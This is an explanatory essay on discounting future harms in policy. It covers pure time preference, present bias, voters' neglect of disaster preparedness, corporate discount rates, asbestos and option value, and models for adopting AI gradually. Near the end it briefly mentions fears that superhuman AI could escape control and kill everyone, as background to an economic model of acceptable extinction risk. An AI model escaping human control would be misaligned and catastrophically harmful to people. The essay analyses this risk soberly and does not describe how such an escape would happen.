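Stern's δ of 0.1% accounts only for the chance that later people will never exist to be harmed. It reduces the weight of a harm in year 60 by about 6%. Even critics of pure time preference mostly accept this reasoning, because it adjusts only for the probability of the harm and counts later people in full if they do exist.

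Beard and Kaczmarek add the condition that the discount rate may include only the background risk of extinction, which the decision under review does not affect. Otherwise, a technology that might wipe out humanity would look better as it became more dangerous, because fewer people would survive to suffer its other effects. Tarsney thinks very few risks meet this condition. Even the danger from asteroids depends on whether people develop the means to deflect them. Dangers that nobody can influence, such as nearby supernovae, are too unlikely to justify more than a negligible rate.

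Mintz-Woo observes that extinction is only one of many outside events that can prevent a policy from having its intended effect. Stern's reasoning therefore implies a δ above 0.1%. But those other risks differ greatly between a flood wall and a vaccine, so estimating them separately for each project would be more accurate, as Parfit recommended for extinction too.

Some economists also worry that if humanity lasted for ever, the sum of undiscounted wellbeing might be infinite under every policy, so nobody could rank policies by it. Greaves cites Partha Dasgupta's reply that any positive δ, however tiny, would solve this. The problem therefore doesn't support a rate of 1%.

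### What voters want

Nordhaus and others argue that a democratic government should discount the future as its citizens do. They say that people care less about their own distant future, and that officials who override this preference replace the public's ethics with their own.

However, people do not always endorse this tendency. Tarsney quotes David Hume, who called his own preference for nearer pleasures a "natural infirmity" and wanted to be free of it. As Revesz argued about pollution, impatience about one's own life also does not carry over to the lives of others. In Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019), Cowen accepts that satisfying a person's preference for having something sooner has some value for them, even if the preference is irrational, but between generations there is no single person whose preference it could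 be.

The evidence supports distinguishing personal impatience from impatience on behalf of society. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, cites one study in which people who were more impatient for themselves were less impatient on behalf of society, and another that found no link between personal impatience and support for four policies with distant benefits.

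Broome objects that a vote among living people excludes those with the most at stake. Tarsney considers another reply more decisive: even if ministers must obey the voters, the voters still have to decide how much weight to give later people, and they cannot use their own preferences to judge whether those preferences are right.

Even the public's preferences are unclear. In an early survey quoted in Resources' *Discounting Human Lives*, respondents were told that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people some years later. They chose between a programme that would save 100 lives now and one that would save a stated number of lives later. From choices like these, researchers concluded that people heavily discount the lives of later generations.

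Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, suspected that the questions were producing the answers. He gave different versions of a survey to 401 people, and the results pointed in opposite directions:

| Question | Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| How does a death from pollution next year compare with one in 100 years? | 64% called them equally bad | No discounting |
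| Save 300 lives in this generation, or 100 in each of three generations? | 80% chose the even spread | No discounting |
| How many lives saved in 100 years would match 100 saved this year? | The median answer was 324 | A δ of about 1.2% |
| Save 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years, or 55 now and 105 in 25 years? | 54% chose the first, which saves ten fewer lives | A δ of at least 0.8% |

Caney cites the first two results as evidence against discounting. Lloyd replies that people can think two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one, and that respondents may have chosen the even spread out of concern for equality. He thinks Frederick's results, taken together, slightly favour discounting. Frederick was more doubtful about the other two results. Asking people to trade lives now for more lives later may suggest to them that later lives ought to count for less,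 and respondents may not have believed that a programme would save the promised lives a century later.

*Do people favour policies that protect future generations* surveyed nearly 10,000 people in Britain about life-saving health policies and flood protection. Only a minority chose the policies that did most for their own generation. Some respondents may have wanted to appear unselfish, but a government still could not cite these surveys as evidence that the public wants a δ of 1%.

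### The bunker

Lloyd is one of the few philosophers who think that closeness in time itself strengthens a duty. He describes a woman trapped for life in a bunker with two missiles. In five days, one will destroy a town of 5,000 people. In seventy years, the other will destroy a town that will then have 6,000. She can disarm only one. Many of the people Lloyd has asked say that she should save the 5,000, and a pure time discount rate (δ) of 0.3% a year is enough to produce that answer.

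Ramsey would have blamed a weak imagination. Lloyd doubts this, because the woman knows neither town, and if we stipulate that life will hardly change in seventy years, the later strangers are as easy to picture as the earlier ones. Uncertainty is harder to exclude. Over seventy years, someone might evacuate the town or the missile might fail, and people may still feel this uncertainty even when told to ignore it.

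Lloyd's positive argument begins with the events that a person can still influence. The woman now, and the people of the first town in five days, can influence nearly all the same events. By the time the second missile fires, the people in its path will be unable to influence seventy years of those events, because they will already have happened. Lloyd suggests that the woman and the people of the first town share a moral burden, and that sharing it creates a special obligation, much as friendship does.

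The argument does not cover those who cannot have moral duties, which on most accounts includes infants and animals. They cannot share the burden, so closeness in time would not strengthen our duties to them. Lloyd also admits that he has no full theory of which relationships create special obligations. Friends have usually done something for each other, but it is not obvious why strangers should owe each other more because they can influence the same events.

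Lloyd thinks the duty to save people weakens the further in the future they live, but never falls below the general duty to save anyone at all. He does not defend a constant discount rate δ. At 1% a year, saving one person today would take priority over saving a billion people about 2,100 years from now, which he finds extremely implausible.

Oddly, this can give the woman a reason to stop her successor in the bunker from doing the right thing. Suppose both missiles were due to fire a century later than in the original case. From that distance, the duty has almost stopped weakening, so she should plan to save the larger group, the 6,000. But five days before the first missile fires, her successor should save the 5,000.

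Lloyd thinks ordinary loyalties can also change in this way. A man sets up a charity to support a museum for his wife's archaeology, knowing that after her death he will marry a cancer researcher and owe more to his new wife's work. He has a reason now to lock the money into the museum. The comparison makes the reversal easier to accept, but the husband can explain his reversal by his change of wife, whereas in the bunker case only the date changes.

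### Rights and the question of who is born

In the running example, the thousand cause the harm, whereas the woman in the bunker did not build the missiles, and many people think that makes a difference. Caney holds that governments may discount some costs and benefits but not violations of human rights. Tarsney compares this with famine. One country may have no duty to relieve a famine in another, but it certainly has a duty not to cause one for its own economic gain. On this view, making polluters stop is no more a gift to later people than making a thief return what he stole is a gift to his victim.

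On this view, if the technology would kill people in year 60, the regulator should not calculate what their deaths are worth today. It is less clear how the view applies to the £600 that each of the million people loses, since not every financial loss violates a human right.

Parfit, too, denied that special relationships affect how wrong it is to inflict grave harm. Mogensen disagrees, because most people think it worse to turn a runaway trolley onto your own child than onto a stranger. Some of the people Lloyd has spoken to even believe that the duty not to kill weakens faster with time than the duty to save. That is hard to accept, because setting a longer timer on a bomb doesn't make the bombing less wrong.

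Parfit discovered the non-identity problem, a difficulty for any argument that relies on harm to later people. A major policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. After a few centuries, everyone alive may be someone who would not have existed without the policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off, so on some definitions it has not harmed them.

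The problem applies only partly to the running example, because anyone over 60 in year 60 had already been born when the regulator decided, and a technology with a thousand users may take decades to change most people's lives. It applies almost completely to the effects of energy policy over several centuries.

The philosopher Duncan Purves argues for discounting later people's harms because the later a person lives, the more likely they are to owe their existence to the policy, and so to have some reason to be glad of it. But once practically everyone owes their existence to the policy, another century of delay does not justify a further discount.

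Mogensen stresses that the non-identity problem does not make later suffering unimportant either. A future with a million sick people is worse than one with a million different people who are healthy, even if none of the sick can complain that they would otherwise have been better off. This compares two outcomes at the same date, so it does not involve δ.

### Why one rate cannot stand for all these reasons

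Tarsney accepts that several arguments for a positive δ draw on real moral considerations. But he argues that a discount rate represents those considerations badly, because none of them is a reason to give later people steadily less weight for ever.

If a government owes more to its living citizens than to people not yet born, the weight given to future harms should fall as the living die and then level off. Almost everyone alive today will be dead within a century, so people 200 years from now should count for as much as people 100 years from now. At a δ of 1%, the later group counts for only 37% as much. A limit on sacrifice restricts the total that present people must give up, regardless of when the harms would occur.

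The philosopher Joseph Heath offers a more practical defence. Governments take most responsibility for people nearby because they know more about them and can help them more cheaply, and for the same reasons each generation might look after itself and its immediate successors. Tarsney answers that cost-benefit analyses already include costs and uncertainty, so adding a discount rate for them counts them twice. The comparison between distance and time also fails for harm, since a state's duty not to cause disasters is just as strong towards people abroad.

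He wants officials to compare costs and benefits without pure time preference and then ask openly how much the living must sacrifice. In the running example, they would report any deaths in year 60 at full weight, alongside the £200m that the thousand would forgo. They could still allow for later people being richer when comparing sums of money, though Tarsney doubts that average growth is a good guide to the losses of the poorest.

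Tarsney also has a political reason for keeping limits on sacrifice out of δ. If economists set δ so that they recommend only the minimum that present people morally owe, governments will probably fall short of it, because they usually do less than their advisers recommend. He would rather economists recommended the best policy, so that a compromise might still meet the minimum.

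## Why people, voters and firms favour immediate benefits

People often give later consequences less weight than they think they should. For example, someone plans to start saving next month, then puts it off again when the month comes. Economists attribute this to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now compared with any later date.

### Plans that people drop

The usual model of present bias comes from Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). A person in this model gives full weight to present wellbeing and multiplies wellbeing t periods later by βD^t. D is an ordinary discount factor, slightly below 1, that reduces the weight by the same percentage for each period of delay. (Laibson writes D as δ, which is different from the yearly rate δ in the Ramsey rule.) β is also below 1 and applies once to all future wellbeing.

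The weights therefore run 1, βD, βD², βD³ and so on. Laibson illustrates them with a β of 0.6 and a D of 0.99, which gives 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582. Waiting one period reduces the weight by 41%, and each further period reduces the remaining weight by only 1%.

Suppose Anna could do an unpleasant job on Tuesday that would lower her wellbeing by 8 units that day and raise it by 10 on Wednesday. Her β is 0.75, and D is close enough to 1 over a few days that we can ignore it.

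| Anna decides on | Effort on Tuesday | Reward on Wednesday | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.75 × 8 = 6 | 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 | +1.5 |
| Tuesday | 1 × 8 = 8 | 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 | −0.5 |

On Monday, both the effort and the reward are in the future, so β reduces them by the same proportion and Anna plans to do the job. On Tuesday, the effort is immediate and she drops the plan, although she has learned nothing new. If her β were above 0.8, she would do the job.

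Even a very high discount rate does not produce this reversal if it is constant. Ben, who discounted his doughnuts at a constant daily rate, would never cancel a plan, because he would weigh Tuesday against Wednesday the same way on Monday as on Tuesday.

Someone who foresees the reversal has a reason to restrict her own future choices. Laibson suggests that people do this by holding assets that are hard to sell quickly, such as pensions and houses. At the end of 1994, such assets made up over two thirds of the $28.5 trillion that American households held. That is weak evidence of present bias, since people also buy houses to live in them. But in Laibson's model, financial technology that lets people borrow instantly against their homes can leave them worse off, because it removes a restraint they were relying on.

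Laibson took the formula from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who had used it in 1968 to describe generations instead of days. In their version, each generation favours its own consumption over that of all later generations by the factor β. It would like the next generation to save generously for the one after, but the next generation will favour itself in the same way.

### How strong present bias is

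To estimate β, researchers compare how people choose between two future dates with how they choose between today and a later date. Most early experiments used money, and several found no present bias. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) also tested work. Participants scheduled tedious tasks over several weeks, and a companion experiment offered them payments at different dates. Their choices about money were almost consistent over time, but they showed considerably more present bias about work.

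This difference makes sense because people do not have to spend money on the day they receive it. Someone with savings can enjoy a meal tonight whether a payment arrives today or next week, so the payment date is a poor guide to when they experience the pleasure. People experience an hour of boredom when it happens, because they cannot save or borrow it as they can money.

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide a budget between two dates. Their best estimate of β, where 1 means no present bias, was 0.95 overall. It was about 0.98 or 0.99 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort. They also found signs that researchers had been somewhat more likely to report strong present bias than weak. Correcting for this gives different results for effort depending on the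 method. One method raises β to 0.99, while two others leave it at 0.90 and 0.93. These differences are not surprising, since the figures come from only nine studies of effort.

A larger study, *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), combined 86 studies and found a stronger bias. It estimated β at 0.94 for money (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97) and 0.75 for other rewards (0.64 to 0.86). The estimate for effort fell between those for money and for rewards that people consume directly. On these figures, Anna's β of 0.75 is realistic for something like food but probably too low for an unpleasant job. With a β of 0.9, she would have kept to her plan.

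Present bias sometimes extends to money. In an experiment with 697 low-income Chinese high-school students, Cheung and colleagues found strong present bias for both money and food, and their measures of it predicted the students' drinking and school performance. One possible explanation for the bias with money is that students who have little of it spend it soon after they get it.

Present bias also weakens quickly once a reward is no longer immediate. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of only a few hours reduced it substantially. Uncertainty weakens it too. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to split 30 to 50 minutes of tasks across two weeks, once two days in advance and once when the work was imminent. The bias was far greater when the consequence of the choice was certain than when it was risky.

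In the running example, nearly all the benefits and harm come after the regulator's decision, so the present-bias factor β multiplies both sides and cancels out. Even where it doesn't cancel, a β of 0.75 reduces the weight of a distant harm by a quarter, whereas discounting at 3% a year for 60 years reduces it by 83%. Present bias better explains why people keep using something that pleases them immediately, which is why it comes up in debates about self-control and apps.

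Present bias could also explain why people put off prevention. Suppose a town council faces Anna's choice, with a flood wall that costs £8m this year and prevents £10m of losses from next year. With a β of 0.75, the council would vote every year to build the wall next year. But if "now" lasts only a few hours, the cost of paying builders over the coming year also falls in the future, so β should have little effect on the decision. Governments do neglect prevention, so there is probably another cause.

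### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, estimated how federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness each affected the vote for the president's party. They studied more than 3,000 counties in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief was mostly direct payments to people after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood protection, firefighter training and earthquake planning. The researchers compared each county with itself at other elections and allowed for national swings.

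Voters rewarded relief. Preparedness had no detectable effect, and the estimate was slightly below zero.

Federal disaster spending followed the votes, averaging $3.05bn a year on relief and $195m on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Relief rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election. Preparedness fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, excluding a grant programme for firefighters that was mostly about terrorism. Each extra percentage point of a county's vote for the president's party at the previous election was associated with 1.8% more relief. Healy and Malhotra found no such pattern for preparedness, as one would expect if politicians thought it won no votes.

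They also estimated the value of the missing preparedness. Counties that increased preparedness spending by 1% suffered about 0.105% less damage in the following election cycle. One per cent of the spending was $6.7m and 0.105% of the damage was $49.4m, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in that cycle. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, though they wear out. Including the savings in all later cycles, with 4% annual interest and 6% annual depreciation, raises the total to about $15 per dollar.

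The $7.37 return per dollar is an average, and a government that has already chosen its most urgent projects would get less from the next one. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15. Even so, ordinary discounting cannot explain the neglect. If the $7.37 arrived eight years after the dollar was spent, a voter would need a discount rate above 28% a year to think the dollar was wasted.

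Healy and Malhotra suggest several other explanations, most of which do not involve impatience. A relief cheque goes to a particular household, whereas a levee protects everyone behind it. Journalists cover rescues but seldom drainage. A flood may not test a defence until the president who paid for it has left office. When the defence does work, residents cannot see the flood it prevented.

### Whether voters are impatient

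Most Americans say they prefer disaster prevention to relief, which suggests that voters do not simply disregard the future. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked 2,932 Americans in 2021 which the government should put first, and 69% chose prevention while 20% chose relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Support for prevention fell somewhat after respondents read arguments for relief, but support for relief fell by a similar amount after they read arguments for prevention.

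An earlier survey by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino had a similar result. They asked Americans to divide $100m between preparing for disasters and relieving them, and the median respondent gave 48% to preparation. The federal government gave it 3% between 1985 and 2010, according to *Preparation versus relief* (2021), an account of the research from Washington University in St. Louis. Bechtel and Mannino argued that people oppose preparedness because they lack information about its advantages or have the wrong information. Gilens and colleagues think the same answers are better read as support for preparedness.

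Survey respondents can favour prevention without having to act on it, and they may want to look sensible. Gilens and colleagues partly address this problem by looking at real votes. They found that American ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. But ballot measures present voters with a specific project, whereas in an ordinary election a voter can want flood defences and still not know whether the president has built any.

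That would reconcile the two studies, because Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted after the government had spent the money, while Gilens and colleagues measured what people said they wanted. Politicians may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Legislators who believe this will not advertise the prevention they have funded, so voters will not reward it, and the result will seem to confirm the legislators' belief.

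Voters may also doubt that the promised benefits will ever arrive. In a 2012 study, the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews found evidence that much of the opposition to long-term policies comes from this doubt. Lloyd cites the same study for its finding that people who were more impatient for themselves were less impatient on behalf of society. If short-term politics were just individual impatience added up, those people should have been more impatient on behalf of society too.

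Voters' doubt that a promised benefit will arrive is easy to confuse with impatience, because both can produce the same vote. Suppose a government asks a voter to pay £60 now for a benefit of £100 in ten years. At a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is worth £74 today and she should agree. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that a later government will keep the promise, it is worth £37 and she should refuse. An observer who assumed she believed the promise would wrongly conclude from her refusal that her discount rate was above 5%.

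Impatience and doubt call for different responses. Reminding an impatient voter about her grandchildren might change her mind. A doubtful voter may already care about her grandchildren but need a reason to believe that the money will reach them. Her doubt is reasonable, since later governments do cancel programmes and divert funds.

These findings don't prove that voters are patient about everything. Gilens and colleagues mention one study in which people dismissed uncertain future consequences much less for environmental policy than for their own finances, and another that suggests the opposite. They also accept that people can strongly oppose climate policies when they notice what the policies will cost them. Preventing floods and epidemics is popular partly because many of the people who pay for it expect it to protect them. In the running example, the thousand would pay to protect a million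 people they will never meet, and none of these surveys covered a case like that.

### How a firm values a distant bill

A firm can be far-sighted about its own business and still give a distant harm almost no weight. Companies usually judge a project by comparing its return with their cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require. Greenfield and Partnoy (2025), in *The Externality of Discounted Externalities*, put Boeing's cost of capital at about 10%. Start-ups often use rates of 30% or more. These rates include expected inflation and governments' discount rates do not, but the gap between them remains large after adjusting for this. In a survey published in 1995, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers found that the chief executives of large American companies required an average return of about 12% after inflation.

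Suppose the firm in the running example knew for certain that it would have to pay the whole £600m in year 60. At a discount rate of 12%, it would value that bill today at £0.7m. The benefits would be worth £75m, so the firm would go ahead. The bill would have to exceed about £67bn for the firm to decide against it.

In this case the firm expects to pay in full for the harm it causes, but still takes far less care than the public would want because it has a higher discount rate than society. Greenfield and Partnoy call this a second externality, to distinguish it from the usual one, in which firms ignore harm they will not pay for. A company that has to earn 10% for its investors will judge everything it does against that figure, so they do not blame irrational or wicked managers.

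They illustrate the gap with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. If Boeing had foreseen the crashes ten years earlier and expected to pay $10m for each death, or $3.46bn in total, preventing them would have been worth $1.76bn to the company at a corporate discount rate of 7%. At a social rate of 1%, it would have been worth $3.13bn to the public, about $1.4bn more. The choice of 1% makes the gap look wide, but at the UK's new rate of 3% there would still be about $0.8bn of safety spending that was worthwhile for the public but not for the company.

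Differences in discount rates between firms may matter as much as those between firms and governments. Greenfield and Partnoy give the example of electric scooters, a dangerous product that start-ups were the first to sell widely. A firm with a 7% cost of capital that expects to pay a $10m court judgment in five years treats it as a cost of $7.1m today. A start-up discounting at 30% treats the same judgment as a cost of $2.7m, so it will accept the risk for a much smaller profit. Greenfield and Partnoy infer that the riskiest products will tend to come from the companies that discount the future most. Those companies are also the most likely to fail before anyone can sue them, and shareholders are not normally liable for a failed company's debts.

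The claim that all this is rational is flawed, because part of a firm's cost of capital is a reward for bearing risk, and that part is no reason to discount a fixed bill. If the firm had to cover the £600m with safe bonds from the start, the project would no longer be worth doing. The £0.7m figure therefore holds only if the firm can keep the money in its own business for sixty years and nobody checks whether it can pay. Both conditions are met for most distant harms.

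### Whether firms are short-sighted in general

Requiring high returns is different from short-termism, which usually means giving up profitable long-term investments to make current results look better. Managers admit to some of this. In a study published in 2005, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal asked about 400 financial executives what they would do if their company was about to miss its quarterly earnings target. Around 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if this meant a small sacrifice in value.

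These admissions concern hypothetical choices and small sacrifices, so they do not show how much long-term investment companies actually give up. Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued in 2017 that if the damage were large, it would already be visible. Critics had been warning about short-termism since around 1980, and companies that had neglected the future for so long should have become less profitable. Instead, American corporate profits were close to record levels.

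Investors have also put high values on technology companies that were losing money. Amazon went public in 1997 and did not report a full year's profit until 2003. People who bought and held its shares in those years were paying for profits they expected much later. But Greenfield and Partnoy cite a study by Sampson and Shi, which found that investors had come to discount American firms' future cash flows more heavily over the previous three decades. A few companies with exceptional prospects can attract patient investors even while investors in general become less patient.

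Investors can be willing to wait and still have a high discount rate. An investor who requires 30% a year may wait ten years for a return, but only if she expects nearly £14 for every pound she puts in. She will therefore favour businesses that might become enormous. Her willingness to wait does not raise the value of preventing a harm in year 60, which at 30% is worth less than £100 today.

Kaplan's evidence is about profits, so it counts against the view that companies neglect their own future but has little bearing on harms to other people. A technology company that loses money for a decade to win a huge market is taking a long view of its business. If its product also causes damage that the company will never have to pay for, even patient shareholders have no financial reason to value the shares less because of it.

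## Deciding before the harms are known

Unlike the regulator in the running example, real regulators seldom know at the start what harm a new technology will do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change or stop early on, when people can't yet tell what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, jobs, investments and daily habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive and may come too late.

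Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes would come to light quickly and cost little to correct. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem of deciding before the harms are known.

### Asbestos

Asbestos, a fireproof mineral that builders once used widely, is a well-documented example. *Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2001) traces the history of asbestos in one of its case studies on how governments responded to early signs of harm.

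| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1898 | A British factory inspector warns that asbestos dust harms workers |
| 1906 | A French report describes about 50 deaths among workers at an asbestos textile factory |
| 1930 | A British government study finds lung scarring in many long-serving asbestos workers |
| 1931 | The UK introduces dust controls, but only for asbestos factories |
| 1955 | Richard Doll shows that asbestos workers have a high risk of lung cancer |
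| 1960 | Doctors in South Africa link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs |
| 1985 | The UK bans blue and brown asbestos |
| 1999 | The UK bans white asbestos, and the EU agrees to a ban from 2005 |

Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure to asbestos. In Britain, deaths from it peaked at about 2,500 a year in the 2010s, more than a century after the first warning and over a decade after the final ban. According to a Dutch estimate, banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have saved about 34,000 people from asbestos disease.

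Asbestos fits the second half of Collingridge's dilemma better than the first. Nobody knew about the cancers in 1898, but by 1930 the British government knew that the dust was damaging workers' lungs. After that, dependence on the material explains the delay better than ignorance does.

Acting on every early warning would also cause harm, because some warnings are wrong. For the agency's second volume, published in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms and judged that only four really were. One was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, in which the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, per 100,000 people vaccinated.

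The figure of four out of 88 suggests that critics of precaution often choose bad examples, but it does not measure how often precaution is mistaken in general. If regulators block a harmless product early, people may never find out that it was harmless, so the mistake is unlikely to appear on any list.

### When waiting is worth more than acting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that uncertainty can be a reason to wait even for someone who does not mind taking risks. This holds only if the decision cannot be undone and better information is coming. Waiting then has an option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

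Suppose the technology in the running example has a 25% chance of causing the £600m harm and a 75% chance of causing none. It still brings benefits of £10m a year until year 20, when something better replaces it. Once people adopt it, nobody can prevent the harm. If we ignore discounting, adopting it now brings £200m of benefits and an average harm of £150m, so adoption appears to bring a net gain of £50m.

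Now suppose that research will show in five years whether the technology is safe. If the regulator waits, there is a 75% chance that the technology will prove safe and earn £150m over the remaining 15 years. If it proves unsafe, the regulator forbids it and nobody gains or loses anything. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.75 × £150m, or £112.5m, which is more than twice the expected value of adopting now.

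| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Adopt now | £50m |
| Wait five years and learn the truth | £112.5m |
| Wait five years and learn nothing | £0 |
| Adopt now, learn the truth in year 5 and stop in time to prevent the harm | £162.5m |

The last two rows show why both conditions matter. If waiting brings no news, it only loses five years of benefits. If the regulator can stop in time, it should adopt the technology now and collect the benefits while it waits for the research. Even when both conditions hold, adopting now would be better if the research took more than about 13 years, because waiting that long would lose too much of the benefit.

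### What delay costs

In this example, waiting costs only money. If the technology were a vaccine that saved 1,000 lives a year, a five-year delay would result in 5,000 preventable deaths. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people an earlier vaccine would have saved. If a regulator approves a harmful vaccine, however, the victims can be identified, so officials who want to avoid blame have a reason to wait too long.

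The regulator also learns nothing by waiting if the harm can be discovered only through use. In that case, adopting now is worth £50m and waiting five years is worth nothing. The regulator could instead allow a trial with a tenth of the users, which would earn £5m over five years and do £60m of harm if the technology is dangerous. If the trial reveals no harm, everyone can adopt the technology for the remaining 15 years. On average, this approach is worth £102.5m, almost as much as waiting when research can reveal the harm.

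A five-year trial helps only if five years of use is enough to reveal the danger. A trial of that length for asbestos would have shown almost nothing about mesothelioma. To detect harms that develop slowly, regulators need people to use the technology and time to pass, so a small trial has to begin long before widespread use.

### Adopting AI gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to generative AI. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may also lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or disinformation that damages democracy. If that happens, some of the sectors already using it cannot switch back. For example, schools that rely on language models may be unable to remove them even if the models turn out to harm learning.

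In this model, society learns by waiting to see whether a disaster occurs. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and assume that, if it is, it will take an average of 20 years to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to 8%, and after 40 years to 3%.

Adoption of a new technology should begin in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and accelerate as confidence in its safety grows. In the main illustration, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. The discount rate is 4%, a disaster costs between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. If no disaster has occurred, about 3% of sectors should be using the new technology after 20 years, 29% after 30 and all of them after about 40.

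If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption partly because the model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also moves more of the technology's value into the distant future, so a ten-year delay loses relatively little of it. At 3.8% growth and a 4% discount rate, the first ten years account for only 2% of the present value of everything the technology will ever produce, compared with 13% at 2.6% growth.

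In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that badly harms society can still be profitable for the firm. A single tax on all uses would slow adoption but could not correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector differently, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

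The weakest assumption is that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that faster adoption is generally favoured if regulators learn about harms from real use. The result about faster growth also depends on large damages. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner where a disaster would cost a sector less than the technology produces. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so the 40 years is only an illustration.

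Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider learning both from use and from the passage of time. They recommend a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The company in their model may know more than the regulator, and it gains more from success or loses less from failure than society does. A cap is enough because such a company would choose to go slower than the cap only if it saw a good reason for caution, and society benefits from that restraint.

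Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company knows or wants. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, it is also the only such policy that the regulator would always have reason to keep to later. But the proof does not identify the right speed. In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because further scaling caused no significant harm and taught people a great deal.

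### How much extinction risk growth could justify

Some AI researchers fear that AI more capable than humans could escape control and kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much of that risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction.

An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. A 1% annual risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of a year's consumption, while another year of using AI adds 10%. On these figures, society should keep using the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption. If the annual risk were 2%, the loss would be 12%, and society should not start using it.

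How long this takes depends on η, the Ramsey rule's measure of how fast extra money loses value as people get richer (Jones calls it γ). If η is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption has to increase 55-fold before society should stop, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk of extinction has reached 4%.

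In Jones's second model, the risk is one-off instead of yearly. Society either never uses the AI or accepts a single chance of extinction in return for permanently faster growth. He also considers an extreme case in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. Jones does not include η = 1.25, the value Freeman and Groom recommend for the UK, so the figures in that row come from applying his formula.

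| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 1.25 | 17.3% | 40.0% | 32.0% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When η is above 1, wellbeing approaches an upper limit as wealth grows. With an η of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth little more than fast growth. Survival does not lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, people should accept a much larger gamble.

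These results are too sensitive to their assumptions to guide policy directly. Raising η from about 1 to 1.25 halves the acceptable risk in the first column, and economists estimate η from ordinary differences in income, not from 55-fold increases. Jones describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people think extinction would be worse.

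The models also leave out the possibility of making AI safer before using it, which Jones acknowledges could justify a delay. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added the option of pausing to Jones's framework. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. In the corrected version, pausing is best under some assumptions.

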